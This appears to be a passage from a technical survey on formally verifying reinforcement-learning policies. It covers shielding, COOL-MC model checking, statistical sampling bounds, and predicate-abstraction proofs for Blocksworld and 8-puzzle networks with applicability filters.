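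The default method uses "linearly updating intervals", which combine a prior interval with the observed frequencies. If the prior runs from nearly 0 to 1 and counts as much as ten observations, 100 falls in 1,000 crossings give an interval from 0.099 to 0.109. This is much narrower than the 95% interval. If the true risk is 0.1, intervals computed this way from 1,000 crossings would contain it only about 40% of the time. The method therefore learns quickly but provides no statistical guarantee. Hoeffding intervals provide one, but they sometimes remained too wide to be useful.

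The shield permits an action if the agent can still keep the risk of failure over the next 100 steps below 5%. If no action passes, it permits those close to the safest one. After training, the average results over 100 repetitions were:

| Task | States | Reward | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft: keep away from another plane | 1,665 | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion: walk around a predator | 400 | 5.27 | 4.5% |
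| Sinkholes: reach goals between holes | 400 | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads: choose a safe or a lucrative road | 202 | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity: visit checkpoints near a gravity well | 2,000 | 8.27 | 3.9% |

Without a shield, the agent failed 40.1% of the time in Crossroads and 99.2% in Gravity, despite a penalty for failures. Shielding reduced failures but involved a tradeoff. In Gravity, a shield that used the exact probabilities allowed a reward of 19.86 with a failure probability of 4.5%.

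The length of the look-ahead was decisive in Crossroads, where each road takes 100 steps. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the shield let the agent take the dangerous road, and the failure probability was again 40.1%. Updating the shield more often did not reliably help. With an update every 250 episodes, the Antlion agent earned less reward and failed more often, 9.7% of the time.

Pessimism about unfamiliar actions can make the agent less safe. In the aircraft task, the agent first found a mediocre route and collected most of its data there. The intervals along this route narrowed, so it looked safer than the alternatives, and the shield kept the agent on it. An optimistic shield, which assumes the best member of the set, avoids this problem by permitting an action until the data show that it is dangerous.

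Point estimates can cause the same problem. The estimator that Brorholt and colleagues tested initially treats all outcomes of an action as equally likely, so it assigns a 50% chance of failure to an untried action with two outcomes, one of them a failure. This may explain why the agent with this estimator hardly left the starting area in Antlion.

To keep the agent from getting stuck, Brorholt and colleagues let it explore by ignoring the shield in 5% of steps and picking a random action from the full list. Restricting these random choices to permitted actions made little difference in some tasks, but in Antlion and Gravity it prevented the agent from finding better routes. Any unrestricted random action may cause a failure, so this method is acceptable only if the designer can tolerate failures during training. For a machine that must never fail, the data have to come from a simulator or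 from an earlier policy that was already safe.

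## Checking a trained network state by state: COOL-MC and statistical model checking

A shield can protect an agent without any knowledge of its network. After training, an analyst who has a model of the environment can also check the network's own decisions by computing the failure probability of the Markov chain they induce. To build this chain, a program has to run the network state by state, because there is no list of its choices.

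*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a program of the same name that does this and passes the chain to Storm. The user supplies an MDP in the PRISM language, a trained policy, and a property such as `P=? [ F "failure" ]`. The network may have been trained in a different simulator, and COOL-MC does not check that the simulator and the PRISM model agree, so its results apply only to the model.

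### Building the chain

The construction works as follows:

1. Start in the initial state.
2. Feed the state's variables to the network and record the action it chooses.
3. Look up the outcomes of this action in the model and add them to the chain with their probabilities. Ignore all other actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every outcome that is new, unless it already settles the property, as a failure state does.
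5. When no new states are left, pass the chain to Storm, which solves its equations with the methods described earlier.

If the network retreats in the corridor, the chain contains only A, and the program never generates the ledge or the drop. If the network advances in both states, the chain has four states and a failure probability of 0.1.

The program uses only the network's outputs, so it works with any number and type of layers. In 2025, Gross and colleagues used the same construction for locally run language models. They fixed the random seeds so that a given prompt always produced the same answer. These language models generally did worse than networks trained for the task.

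The policy must be memoryless, and the model must have finitely many states and actions. The result also covers only the states in the chain. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) notes that two policies that induce the same chain are indistinguishable by their behaviour. Their networks may still choose different actions in states outside the chain, so an analyst who changes the initial state has to repeat the check.

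### How much smaller the chain is

Three case studies by Gross (2026) give further examples of chain sizes. *COOL-MC* examines a network that orders blood platelets for a blood bank. Another paper, also titled *COOL-MC*, examines one that plans the maintenance of three bridges. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* examines one that chooses drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

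| Task | MDP: states | MDP: transitions | Chain: states | Chain: transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi with limited fuel | 8,576 | 39,608 | 252 | 507 |
| Stock trading | 14,760 | 89,506 | 130 | 377 |
| Platelet orders | 1,684,220 | 20,369,593 | 5,209 | 41,987 |
| Bridge maintenance | 156,579 | 50,915,203 | 27,856 | 227,468 |
| Sepsis treatment | 717 | 112,821 | 717 | 35,045 |
| Collision avoidance, 10×10 | 1,077,628 | 118,595,768 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 |

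The chain is small when the agent's choices determine where it can go. The taxi policy reaches only 3% of the states. In the collision task, an agent and two moving obstacles can be placed on a grid of 100 cells in exactly a million ways, so the policy evidently rules out none of them. The policy only removes three of the four actions in each state, which cuts the transitions to a quarter.

The property being checked, as well as the policy, can reduce the number of states. In the bridge study, the chain has 27,856 states when checking whether any bridge fails, but 5,174 when checking whether any bridge falls into poor condition, because the chain is built only until the first bridge becomes poor.

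On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, Storm could not analyse the full MDP of the 10×10 collision task. COOL-MC took 52 minutes to build the chain, and Storm then checked it in less than four minutes. On a 12×12 grid, COOL-MC built a chain of almost three million states, but the check failed.

### Bridges and blood platelets

In the bridge study, each bridge has a condition from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed). Every year for 20 years, the agent chooses one of four measures for each bridge: nothing, minor maintenance, major maintenance or replacement, at a cost of 0, 1, 2 or 4 units. It has a budget of 10 units, which the model resets every four years. Gross trained a network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons using PPO, then checked four properties:

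| Event | Probability | Chain: states | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bridge fails | 0.0355 | 27,856 | 51 s |
| A bridge reaches critical condition | 0.1191 | 13,766 | 20 s |
| A bridge reaches poor condition | 0.3616 | 5,174 | 7 s |
| The budget runs out | 0.00000117 | 27,033 | 57 s |

The policy meets a risk limit of 5%, but Storm's analysis of the full MDP shows that the lowest achievable probability is 0 for all four events. Gross made up many of the deterioration rates, so the figures don't describe real bridges.

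In the platelet study, the network decides each weekday how many units to order, given the age of the stock and the day of the week. Platelets expire after about five days, and demand is random. The model uses two steps per day, one for the order and one for the demand. With this network, the probability of running out within 200 steps (100 days) is 0.029. With the best possible policy, it would be about $3 \times 10^{-10}$.

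Gross also asked how likely the stock is to run out without first falling below five units. The probability is 0.015, so about half of the shortages would give the staff no warning.

In both studies, the full MDP was small enough for Storm to find a much safer policy than the trained one. Gross justifies training a network on the grounds that larger models cannot be analyzed this way. The two studies therefore illustrate the method on models that do not require it.

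### When the network's first choice is inapplicable

Step 3 of the construction requires the chosen action to have outcomes in the model. An inapplicable action has none, but the network may still give it the highest score. In the bridge study, Gross specifies that the simulator then takes the first available action in lexicographic (dictionary) order. The description of how COOL-MC builds the chain omits this rule and treats the network's choice as available.

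The user guide of *MC PIA*, a variant of COOL-MC, recommends making every action available in every state if possible, because an agent that picks an unavailable action during training receives a penalty. A modeller who follows this advice has to define what each otherwise unavailable action does, which at least makes the convention visible in the PRISM file.

In the corridor, much depends on the convention. On the ledge, the network ranks the inapplicable *jump* first, *advance* second and *retreat* third.

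| Rule | Action on the ledge | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| First applicable action in lexicographic order | advance | 0.1 |
| The same rule, with *advance* renamed *walk* | retreat | 0 |
| Applicable action with the highest score | advance | 0.1 |
| No transition, so the run stops there | none | 0 |

Under a risk limit of 0.05, renaming an action changes the verdict from unsafe to safe, although the network and the environment stay the same. The lexicographic rule can also make a policy look more dangerous than it would be with an applicability filter. If the network preferred *retreat* to *advance*, the filter would choose *retreat*, but the rule would still choose *advance*.

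In the bridge model, an action is available only if the remaining budget covers its cost. The first action in lexicographic order is `a0_0_0`, which means doing nothing to any of the three bridges. Suppose one bridge is about to fail, 3 units are left, and the network chooses to replace the bridge for 4. The rule then substitutes `a0_0_0`, so the agent does no maintenance. With an applicability filter, the agent would take the highest-scoring action within budget, perhaps major maintenance for 2 units.

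The rule may also contribute to the tiny probability of running out of money, which Gross interprets as a sign of conservative spending. The replacement action is free, so an agent that keeps choosing measures it cannot afford would never spend its last units.

The result is meaningful only if the chain uses the same rule as the deployed system. An applicability filter is easier to reproduce than the lexicographic rule because it does not depend on action names.

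### Policies that choose at random

Many trained networks output a probability for each action. COOL-MC originally handled them by following only the likeliest action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extended the construction to include every action with a positive probability. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then the average over these actions:

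$$P^{\pi}(s)(s') = \sum_{a \in A(s)} \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s,a)(s').$$

For example, if the agent chooses *up* with probability 0.3, and *up* leads to a certain state with probability 0.2, this action contributes 0.06 to the probability of moving there.

The two checks can give different results. If an agent on the ledge retreats with probability 0.9 and advances with probability 0.1, its most likely action is always to retreat, so the first check gives a failure probability of 0. The real agent eventually tries to cross, so it fails with probability 0.1. Gross and Spieker found an extreme case in a game where a climber must avoid falling objects.

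| Task and event | Likeliest action: result, states, time | All actions: result, states, time | States in the MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climber: a collision ever happens | 0.0; 8,192; 146 s | 1.0; 40,960; 1,313 s | 40,960 |
| Crossing a busy road: reaches the other side | 0.7; 123; 2.5 s | 0.7; 496; 11 s | 496 |
| Avoiding obstacles: collision within 100 steps | 0.84; 625; 1.5 s | 0.84; 15,625; 1,325 s | 15,625 |

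In the climbing game, an agent that always takes its most likely action never collides, while one that samples its actions is certain to collide eventually. The relevant result depends on how the agent will choose actions after training. The 2026 studies treat their policies as deterministic, so their figures do not apply to an agent that samples its actions.

With all actions included, the chain had as many states as the full MDP in every test. Softmax gives every action a nonzero probability, so a sampling agent can reach every state that any agent can reach. The construction still produces the failure probability of this policy rather than a bound for all policies. A mask can make the chain smaller by setting the probability of forbidden actions to zero.

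The formula also needs a convention for inapplicable actions, because it leaves out the probability that an unmasked policy assigns to those actions, such as the 0.77 for *jump* on the ledge. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum gives the same result as an applicability filter.

### Changing the policy and checking again

Because the check is automatic, an analyst can alter the policy and see how the failure probability changes. In the bridge study, Gross replaced the exact condition of the first bridge with one of three rough levels. The failure probability barely changed, from 0.03547 to 0.03542, so this policy does not need precise inspections of that bridge. In earlier experiments, Gross and Spieker removed individual inputs from the network. When they removed an agent's own horizontal position, its probability of avoiding collisions for 100 steps fell from 0.68 to 0.25.

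A related technique deals with missing information. Suppose a taxi's sensor cannot distinguish fuel levels 8, 9 and 10. Gross and colleagues then allow every action that the network would choose at any of these levels. If $q$ stands for the other state variables and $K$ for the group of levels that contains the true one, the set of allowed actions is

$$\tau(q,i) = \bigcup_{k \in K} \{\pi(q,k)\} \qquad \text{for } i \in K.$$

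Some states now have several allowed actions, so the result is an MDP instead of a Markov chain. Its minimum and maximum failure probabilities are the best and worst cases for the taxi with the imprecise sensor.

The sepsis study illustrates why a good result in the model may not be enough. Gross used other researchers' model, which has 25 dose combinations and is derived from about 17,000 patient records. The trained policy achieved a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest possible in this model; the lowest is 0.633. But in 93.4% of states, the most important input was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. The policy may have learned to continue earlier treatment instead of responding to the patient's condition. That works in the model but could fail with patients whose earlier treatment was different.

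### Sampling runs instead of building the chain

If the chain is too large, a program can simulate the agent many times and count the failures. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes this method, which Gros and colleagues developed and called deep statistical model checking. At each step, the program uses the network to choose an action, then samples the action's outcome from the model. It stores only the current run, so the whole chain does not have to fit in memory.

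Gros and colleagues tested the method on Racetrack, a benchmark in which a car has to reach a finish line on a grid in as few steps as possible without hitting a wall. The state is the car's position and velocity. In each step, the agent can change the velocity by at most one unit along each axis, and in the usual noisy version the change sometimes has no effect.

How many runs are enough? Let $p$ be the true failure probability and $\hat p$ the share of $n$ independent runs that fail. Let $X$ be 1 if a run fails and 0 otherwise. For any $t > 0$,

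$$\Pr(\hat p - p \ge \varepsilon) \;\le\; e^{-tn\varepsilon}\,\big(\mathbb{E}\,e^{t(X-p)}\big)^n \;\le\; e^{-tn\varepsilon + nt^2/8}.$$

The first step is Markov's inequality, and the second is a lemma by Hoeffding for random variables that stay within an interval of length 1. The bound is smallest at $t = 4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The same bound holds for estimates that are too low, so

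$$\Pr(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must not exceed 0.05:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.01^2} = \frac{3.6889}{0.0002} \approx 18{,}444.4.$$

The program therefore needs 18,445 runs, whether the model has a thousand states or $10^{50}$. Raising the confidence to 99% increases this only to 26,492 runs, but reducing the error to 0.001 instead requires 100 times the original number, about 1.84 million.

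Sampling sometimes takes more computation than checking every state. In the bridge study, 18,445 runs of 20 years would take about 369,000 decisions, while COOL-MC queries the network once for each of 27,856 states. A sampled estimate of 0.0355 with an error of 0.01 would also be too imprecise to determine whether the policy meets a risk limit of 0.04.

Like COOL-MC, the method needs a model that a program can execute. In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) start from recorded runs instead. They group similar states, estimate the transitions between the groups, and check the resulting graph with Storm. If Storm finds no violation, the policy may still be unsafe, because the recordings may not include the dangerous transitions. Their program then simulates more runs from risky states and steers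 them towards situations that the recordings cover poorly.

### Rare failures

An error of 0.01 is small if the failure probability $p$ is 0.3, but too large for the estimate to be useful if $p$ is 0.0001. If no run fails, the analyst can calculate a tighter bound on $p$ directly, because $n$ runs all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$.

| True failure probability | Chance of no failure in 18,445 runs | Failure-free runs needed to rule it out with 95% confidence |
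|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | almost 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 83% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98% | about 3 million |

If 18,445 sampled runs contain no failure, then with 95% confidence the failure probability is below about 1 in 6,000. A system that performs a million runs a year could still fail more than 100 times in that year. In the bridge study, a sample of this size would almost certainly include no case where the budget runs out. COOL-MC and Storm computed the probability of that event in less than a minute.

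Failures that take a long time to develop are also easy to miss, because the program has to stop each run at some point. A run that stops after 1,000 steps doesn't show what would happen later. For example, a policy that drives in circles on the racetrack may never reach the finish or a wall.

No number of successful runs can prove that failure is impossible. The chain proves that no failure state is reachable if the program has followed every possible outcome of the network's choices without finding one. When the state space is too large for this search, a proof requires an abstraction that covers many states at once.

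## Proving Blocksworld and sliding-puzzle policies safe when inapplicable actions are filtered out

Even a policy for a small puzzle can reach too many states to check one by one. In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) found that a program listing all reachable states took less than a second on Racetrack but ran out of its 4 GB of memory on every other benchmark.

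Policy predicate abstraction sorts the states into groups and searches for a path to failure through the groups. Two later papers automated the choice of groups and added a filter that removes inapplicable actions. The filter makes the proofs much harder, and it changed whether some policies were found safe.

### The puzzles and their policies

In Blocksworld, an agent lifts and stacks blocks one at a time. It fails if too many blocks are on the table, which in the 2022 experiments meant all of them at once. In the 8-puzzle, eight tiles slide around a 3×3 board with one empty position, and one randomly chosen tile must never occupy one randomly chosen position. In Transport, a truck delivers packages across a bridge and must not carry more than one package over it at a time. A policy has to be safe from every permitted start state. Vinzent and colleagues count 4,900 of these states in the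 8-puzzle and more than 11.7 million in Transport.

Moves in the first two puzzles can fail, and a counter for each block or tile records the failures. The verification includes a failed move among the possible outcomes and evaluates the policy by the worst one. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) instead bounds the probability of failure.

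The policies are feed-forward networks trained with Q-learning. Each has two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 ReLU neurons, which compute $\max(x, 0)$. For Blocksworld with four, six or eight blocks and for the 8-puzzle, there are "cost-aware" policies that try to avoid failed moves and "cost-ignoring" ones that do not. Including three Transport policies, there are 27 in total.

The networks choose from very few actions. In the 8-puzzle, these are *left*, *right*, *up* and *down*. Blocksworld has one action for each block and one for the table. Choosing a block lifts it if the agent's hand is empty, and otherwise puts the held block on top of it. Vinzent and colleagues designed the actions this way because networks with long action lists often picked inapplicable ones.

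### Grouping states by linear conditions

A predicate is a linear condition on the state variables, such as $x \ge y$. Two states belong to the same group if they satisfy the same predicates, so $n$ predicates produce at most $2^n$ groups. Action $a$ leads from group $G$ to group $G'$ if

$$\text{there are } s \in G \text{ and } s' \in G' \text{ with } s' \in T(s,a) \text{ and } \pi(s) = a,$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the set of possible outcomes, as before. Every real run of the policy corresponds to a path through the groups. If no path leads from a group that contains a start state to one that contains a failure state, the policy is therefore safe.

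A path to failure, however, does not prove that the policy is unsafe, because the groups over-approximate the policy's real behavior. One step may enter a group at a state $s_1$ and the next step may leave it from a different state $s_2$, but no real run can jump from $s_1$ to $s_2$.

Classical predicate abstraction leaves out the condition $\pi(s) = a$, so it describes what any agent could do. In an example from Vinzent and colleagues, $x$ and $y$ range from 0 to 5, the only predicate is $x \ge y$, and an action that requires $x \ge y$ lowers $x$ by 1. To check whether this action can lead to the group of states where $x < y$, a solver searches for integers with $x \ge y$, $x' = x - 1$ and $x' < y$. It finds $x = y = 1$, so some agent could take the step.

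Suppose a network gives this action the score $x - y$ and gives two other actions the scores 1 and 0. The step is possible only where $x = y$. The action's score there is 0, which is lower than the score of 1, so the policy does not select it and the policy's abstraction does not contain the step.

### Including the network in the query

Vinzent and colleagues use an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. They include the network by adding equations for all its neurons. Each ReLU neuron outputs either its input or zero, so the solver has to distinguish two cases for each one. A network with two layers of 64 neurons has up to $2^{128}$ combinations of cases.

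The general-purpose solver Z3 could rarely handle this. Vinzent and colleagues had more success with Marabou, a solver specialised in neural networks, which treats the state variables as real numbers. If Marabou finds no real solution, there is no integer solution either. If it returns a solution in which a tile is at position 2.5, the program runs Marabou again, once with the position at most 2 and once with it at least 3. It repeats this until it finds an integer solution or rules them all out, so the final answer is exact.

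Each query concerns a single decision and contains one copy of the network. Bounded model checking, a common alternative, searches for failing runs of a fixed length and needs one copy of the network for every step. In the six- and eight-block tasks, it had covered runs of only four to six steps when it reached its 12-hour limit.

The choice of predicates greatly affects the running time. With few predicates, the groups are large and each query about the network takes a long time, but using many predicates creates too many groups. For Blocksworld, the fastest abstraction distinguished everything except the counters for failed moves. In 2022, Vinzent and colleagues still supplied the predicates by hand, which Mazouni and colleagues criticise because it adds a lot of work for the tester.

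### False alarms and their repair

Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, find the predicates automatically with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a standard technique in software verification. The program starts without predicates, so all states are in one group, and repeats these steps:

1. Search for a path through the groups from a start state to a failure state. If there is none, the policy is safe.
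2. Otherwise, look for a real run from a start state to failure that uses the same operators as the path, ignoring the policy. If no such run exists, the dynamics of the environment rule out the path. Add predicates and return to step 1.
3. If there is such a run, give each of its states to the network. If the network always chooses the action on the path, the policy is unsafe. If it chooses differently somewhere, the policy rules out this run. Add predicates and return to step 1.

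A small example needs both kinds of repair. A robot in front of a drop can *advance* into it or *wait*. Its battery level $b$ is between 0 and 9 and never changes. Runs start with $b \ge 5$, and the network selects *advance* only if $b \le 2$, so the policy is safe.

| Round | Predicates | Path to failure | Reason for the false alarm | New predicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | no step needed, since all states share a group | dynamics: no start state is in the drop | "in the drop" |
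| 2 | "in the drop" | *advance*, which the network chooses at $b = 2$ | policy: from the start state $b = 7$, the network waits | $b > 2$ |
| 3 | "in the drop", $b > 2$ | none | | |

When the dynamics rule out a path, the program works backwards along it from the condition that could not be met. For each operator, it computes the weakest precondition, which is exactly what must hold before the operator for the condition to hold afterwards. If the failure condition is $x \ge 9$ and the last two operators each add 1 to $x$, the new predicates are $x \ge 9$, $x \ge 8$ and $x \ge 7$. With these predicates, the groups at each point of the path separate states that will lead to failure from states that won't.

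When the policy rules out a run, the program needs predicates that separate states where the network chooses the action from states where it does not. Vinzent and colleagues tried two methods. Witness splitting compares the state on the run ($b = 7$) with the state the solver used to justify the step ($b = 2$) and adds a bound for each variable that differs. Concretization exclusion separates the state on the run from all others, in this example with the predicates $b \le 6$ and $b \ge 8$. This would leave the start states 5 and 6 in the same group as 2, so the next round would produce another false alarm. With either method, the program also adds the weakest preconditions of the new predicates.

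Witness splitting solved three more tasks than concretization exclusion, though concretization exclusion was sometimes faster on easy tasks. Both methods use bounds on single variables, which only approximate the boundary between the network's decisions. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) looks for predicates that better suit the particular policy.

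Step 3 checks only one run, although the policy might actually follow a different run with the same operators. Checking all of them would again require a copy of the network for every step. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the loop still reaches the correct verdict, given enough time and memory. Each repair separates at least two states that had been in the same group, and because the number of states is finite, the loop can make only finitely many repairs.

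With a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB per policy, witness splitting proved 14 of the 27 policies safe and 6 unsafe. The hardest Blocksworld proof, for a policy with eight blocks, took 29,156 seconds and used 64 predicates. The policy caused seven of the proof's 32 rounds of refinement. The program searches first the groups whose predicates agree most closely with the failure condition, and it solved seven fewer tasks without this rule.

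For comparison, Vinzent and colleagues translated the networks into the input language of nuXmv, a leading general-purpose model checker. It found failures for the same six unsafe policies and was 10 to 100 times faster on three of them, but it did not prove any policy safe.

### The applicability filter as a formula

The policies in these experiments could choose any action in any state, and the run ended if the action was inapplicable. In 2024, Vinzent and Hoffmann added the applicability filter to the policy that the solver analyses.

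Without the filter, the network chooses action $a$ if its score is higher than all others:

$$\bigwedge_{a' \ne a} z(s,a) > z(s,a').$$

With the filter, an applicable action $a$ wins if every other action either has a lower score or is inapplicable:

$$\bigwedge_{a' \ne a} \big(\, z(s,a) > z(s,a') \;\lor\; a' \notin A(s) \,\big).$$

On the ledge in the corridor example, *jump* scores 3.5, *advance* scores 2.0, and *retreat* scores 1.0. Because *jump* is inapplicable, *advance* satisfies the second formula but not the first.

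The added "or" is expensive because "inapplicable" is itself a complicated condition. An action is inapplicable if the guards of all its operators fail, and a guard fails if at least one of its linear conditions fails. If $O(a')$ is the set of operators for $a'$ and each guard consists of the conditions $g_{o,1}, \dots, g_{o,m}$, the part of the formula about $a'$ becomes

$$z(s,a) > z(s,a') \;\lor\; \bigwedge_{o \in O(a')} \big(\neg g_{o,1} \lor \dots \lor \neg g_{o,m}\big).$$

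Marabou accepts a disjunction only as a flat list of alternatives, each a set of linear conditions that must all hold, so this nested form has to be translated. The obvious translation creates one alternative for every way of picking one failed condition from each operator, which gives $m^k$ alternatives for $k$ operators with $m$ conditions each. Four operators with three conditions each give $3^4 = 81$ alternatives, each with four conditions in addition to the comparison of scores.

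Vinzent and Hoffmann avoid this by writing a separate disjunction for each operator:

$$\bigwedge_{o \in O(a')} \big(\, z(s,a) > z(s,a') \lor \neg g_{o,1} \lor \dots \lor \neg g_{o,m} \,\big).$$

This is equivalent because if $a$ has the higher score, all the disjunctions are true, and otherwise every operator needs a failed condition. In the example, four disjunctions, each with four alternatives, replace the 81 combinations.

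The saving matters a great deal in Blocksworld, where one action stands for many operators. With eight blocks, the action for one block has 15 operators, not counting the copies for failed moves. Seven put another block on top of it, seven lift it off another block, and one picks it up from the table. If each guard had three conditions, the obvious translation would have $3^{15}$ combinations, or about 14 million. The filter is harder to express because the action lists are short, which also made the networks easier to train.

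### Removing conditions that are already settled

Many of the remaining conditions have the same truth value throughout a group, so the solver does not need to consider them. While building the abstraction, the program already tests whether each operator is applicable anywhere in the group. If an operator is applicable nowhere in the group, its disjunction is true, so the program omits the disjunction. For example, if the predicates place the 8-puzzle's empty position in a corner, two of the four moves are inapplicable, and the program omits all disjunctions about them.

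A second check uses the known range of each variable. Let $lo_v$ and $up_v$ be the lowest and highest values of $v$ that the query permits. A condition $\sum_v d_v v \ge c$ always holds if

$$\sum_{d_v > 0} d_v\, lo_v + \sum_{d_v < 0} d_v\, up_v \;\ge\; c,$$

because the left side is the smallest value the sum can take. Exchanging $lo_v$ and $up_v$ gives the largest value, and if that is below $c$, the condition never holds. Suppose a guard requires $x - y \ge 3$, where $x$ is between 0 and 5 and $y$ is 4 or 5. The difference is at most 1, so the guard always fails and the program can drop the operator's disjunction. If a guard condition always holds, the program only removes the alternative that it fails.

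The same check can also show that one action always outscores another, because Marabou computes ranges for the network's outputs too. If $a$ always scores at least 2 in a group and $a'$ never scores more than 1.5, the guards of $a'$ are irrelevant in that group.

Marabou introduces an auxiliary variable for every linear condition in a disjunction, and the comparison of scores now occurs once per operator. Vinzent and Hoffmann also changed Marabou to let identical expressions share one variable, but this made little difference to the running time.

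### Stopping at the goal

To verify the reach-avoid property, Vinzent and Hoffmann add the condition "not at the goal" to the guard of every operator and to the failure condition. If the goal has several conditions, "not at the goal" is another disjunction, because it means that at least one of them fails. The program can simplify this disjunction in the same ways and omit it in any group without goal states. In the experiments, this change added little time and did not change any verdicts.

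The definition does not specify how to classify a state that is both a goal and a failure, such as a truck arriving at its destination with a forbidden load. Vinzent and Hoffmann count a run that reaches a failure state as unsafe only if it contains no goal state, so they would accept this arrival. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, exclude goal states only before the run's last state, so they would call a policy that leads to this arrival unsafe.

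### Running times with and without the filter

The experiments used the same 27 policies and the same limits of 12 hours and 4 GB. The table gives running times in seconds for some of the policies, and a dash means the program reached a limit. The last column is for the earlier method, which used neither the filter nor the reach-avoid property.

| Policy (neurons per layer) | Filter, no improvements | Filter, one disjunction per operator | Filter, all improvements | No filter |
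|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, cost-ignoring (16) | 8,550 | 27 | 17 | 5 |
| 4 blocks, cost-ignoring (64) | 29,202 | 1,534 | 214 | 14 |
| 4 blocks, cost-aware (16) | 41,459 | 113 | 40 | 27 |
| 6 blocks, cost-ignoring (16) | – | 39,090 | 22,756 | 98 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-ignoring (16) | – | 77 | 67 | 38 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-ignoring (32) | – | 13,820 | 12,263 | 15,789 |
| All 27 policies: number decided | 7 | 17 | 18 | 19 |

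On the smallest network, the improvements made verification about 500 times faster. The range check alone achieved most of this speedup, reducing the time to 18 seconds. With six blocks, however, the program never finished without separate disjunctions for the operators.

Vinzent and Hoffmann conclude that verification with and without the filter is now close in speed. This is true for the 8-puzzle and the smallest Blocksworld policies, but with six blocks the filter still made one proof more than 200 times slower. Across all of Blocksworld, the program decided nine policies with the filter and 13 without it.

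### The 8-puzzle policy that was safe because it stalled

Without the filter, the program proved that the cost-ignoring 8-puzzle policy with 32 neurons per layer is safe, but with the filter it found a run in which the forbidden tile reaches the forbidden position.

Vinzent and Hoffmann attribute the difference to stalling, which is the only possible explanation. The filter changes the policy's choice only in states where the network's top-ranked action is inapplicable. If the top-ranked action had been applicable at every step of the failing run, the unfiltered policy could have followed the same run and would have been unsafe too. So at some point in that run, the unfiltered policy must pick an inapplicable action, such as sliding a tile into the empty position from outside the board, and stop before the failure.

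The same reasoning shows that the filter cannot make an unsafe policy safe. Every choice in a failing run of the unfiltered policy is applicable and has the highest score of all actions, so the filtered policy makes the same choices. An analyst could therefore check the policy without the filter first, which is usually faster. If the program finds a failing run that does not pass through the goal, the filtered policy is also unsafe. For an unsafe policy with eight blocks, this would have taken 82 seconds instead of 674. But a proof that the policy is safe without the filter does not prove that it is safe with the filter.

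Comparing the two papers reveals a second reversal. In 2023, Vinzent and colleagues proved the cost-ignoring 8-puzzle policy with 64 neurons per layer safe without a filter, after 42,286 seconds, just within the time limit. Vinzent and Hoffmann found the same policy unsafe with the filter, but their own unfiltered check ran out of time, so their comparison does not show the reversal. All six 8-puzzle policies were unsafe with the filter. In Blocksworld and Transport, the filtered and unfiltered verdicts agreed wherever both checks finished.

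Vinzent's *PPAToolset*, the published software for these experiments, has separate options for the filter and the reach-avoid property, both off by default.

### What changes if the network is trained with the filter

Vinzent and Hoffmann reused networks trained without a filter so that they could compare running times directly. The filtered policy continues from states where the original agent would have been stuck, and training may have given the network little experience of the states that follow. The 8-puzzle result therefore shows that adding a filter after training can expose failures, but not how often a policy trained with the filter would be unsafe in practice.

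The running times may not carry over to networks trained with a mask either. According to the 2022 paper, the tested networks mostly choose applicable actions, so they must usually give inapplicable ones lower scores. The solver can then often settle a disjunction by comparing scores alone. Training with a mask, as in the strategy game, never directly corrects an action's score in states where the action is inapplicable, so these scores can be high. The solver would then have to examine the guards more often, which could slow verification, though the experiments do not test this.

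### Policies that are easier to verify

Another approach replaces the network with a policy that is easier for a solver to analyse. Policy predicate abstraction works with any policy for which a solver can decide whether a step between two groups of states is possible. In 2024, Jain and colleagues applied it to tree ensembles and implemented the filter as additional trees that penalise inapplicable actions. Verification was typically orders of magnitude faster than for neural networks, with policies of similar quality. In *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, Schubert and Höller (2026) verified more of these tree policies in less time by storing sets of reachable states as binary decision diagrams instead of using predicates.

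Scherer Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (August 2026), tested a design that is closer to an ordinary network. The first layer of a formula neural network turns the state into yes-or-no features. Each neuron in the next layer is a logical formula that joins some of these features with "and" or with "or", for example "the truck is at the bridge and carries at most one package". The output layer adds up weights for the formulas that are true:

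$$z(s,a) = b_a + \sum_i W_{a,i}\, \varphi_i(s), \qquad \varphi_i(s) \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The policy then takes the applicable action with the highest score, so the filter is part of the policy's definition. During training, the program replaces the logical functions with smooth ones when computing gradients, because a yes-or-no value has no useful gradient.

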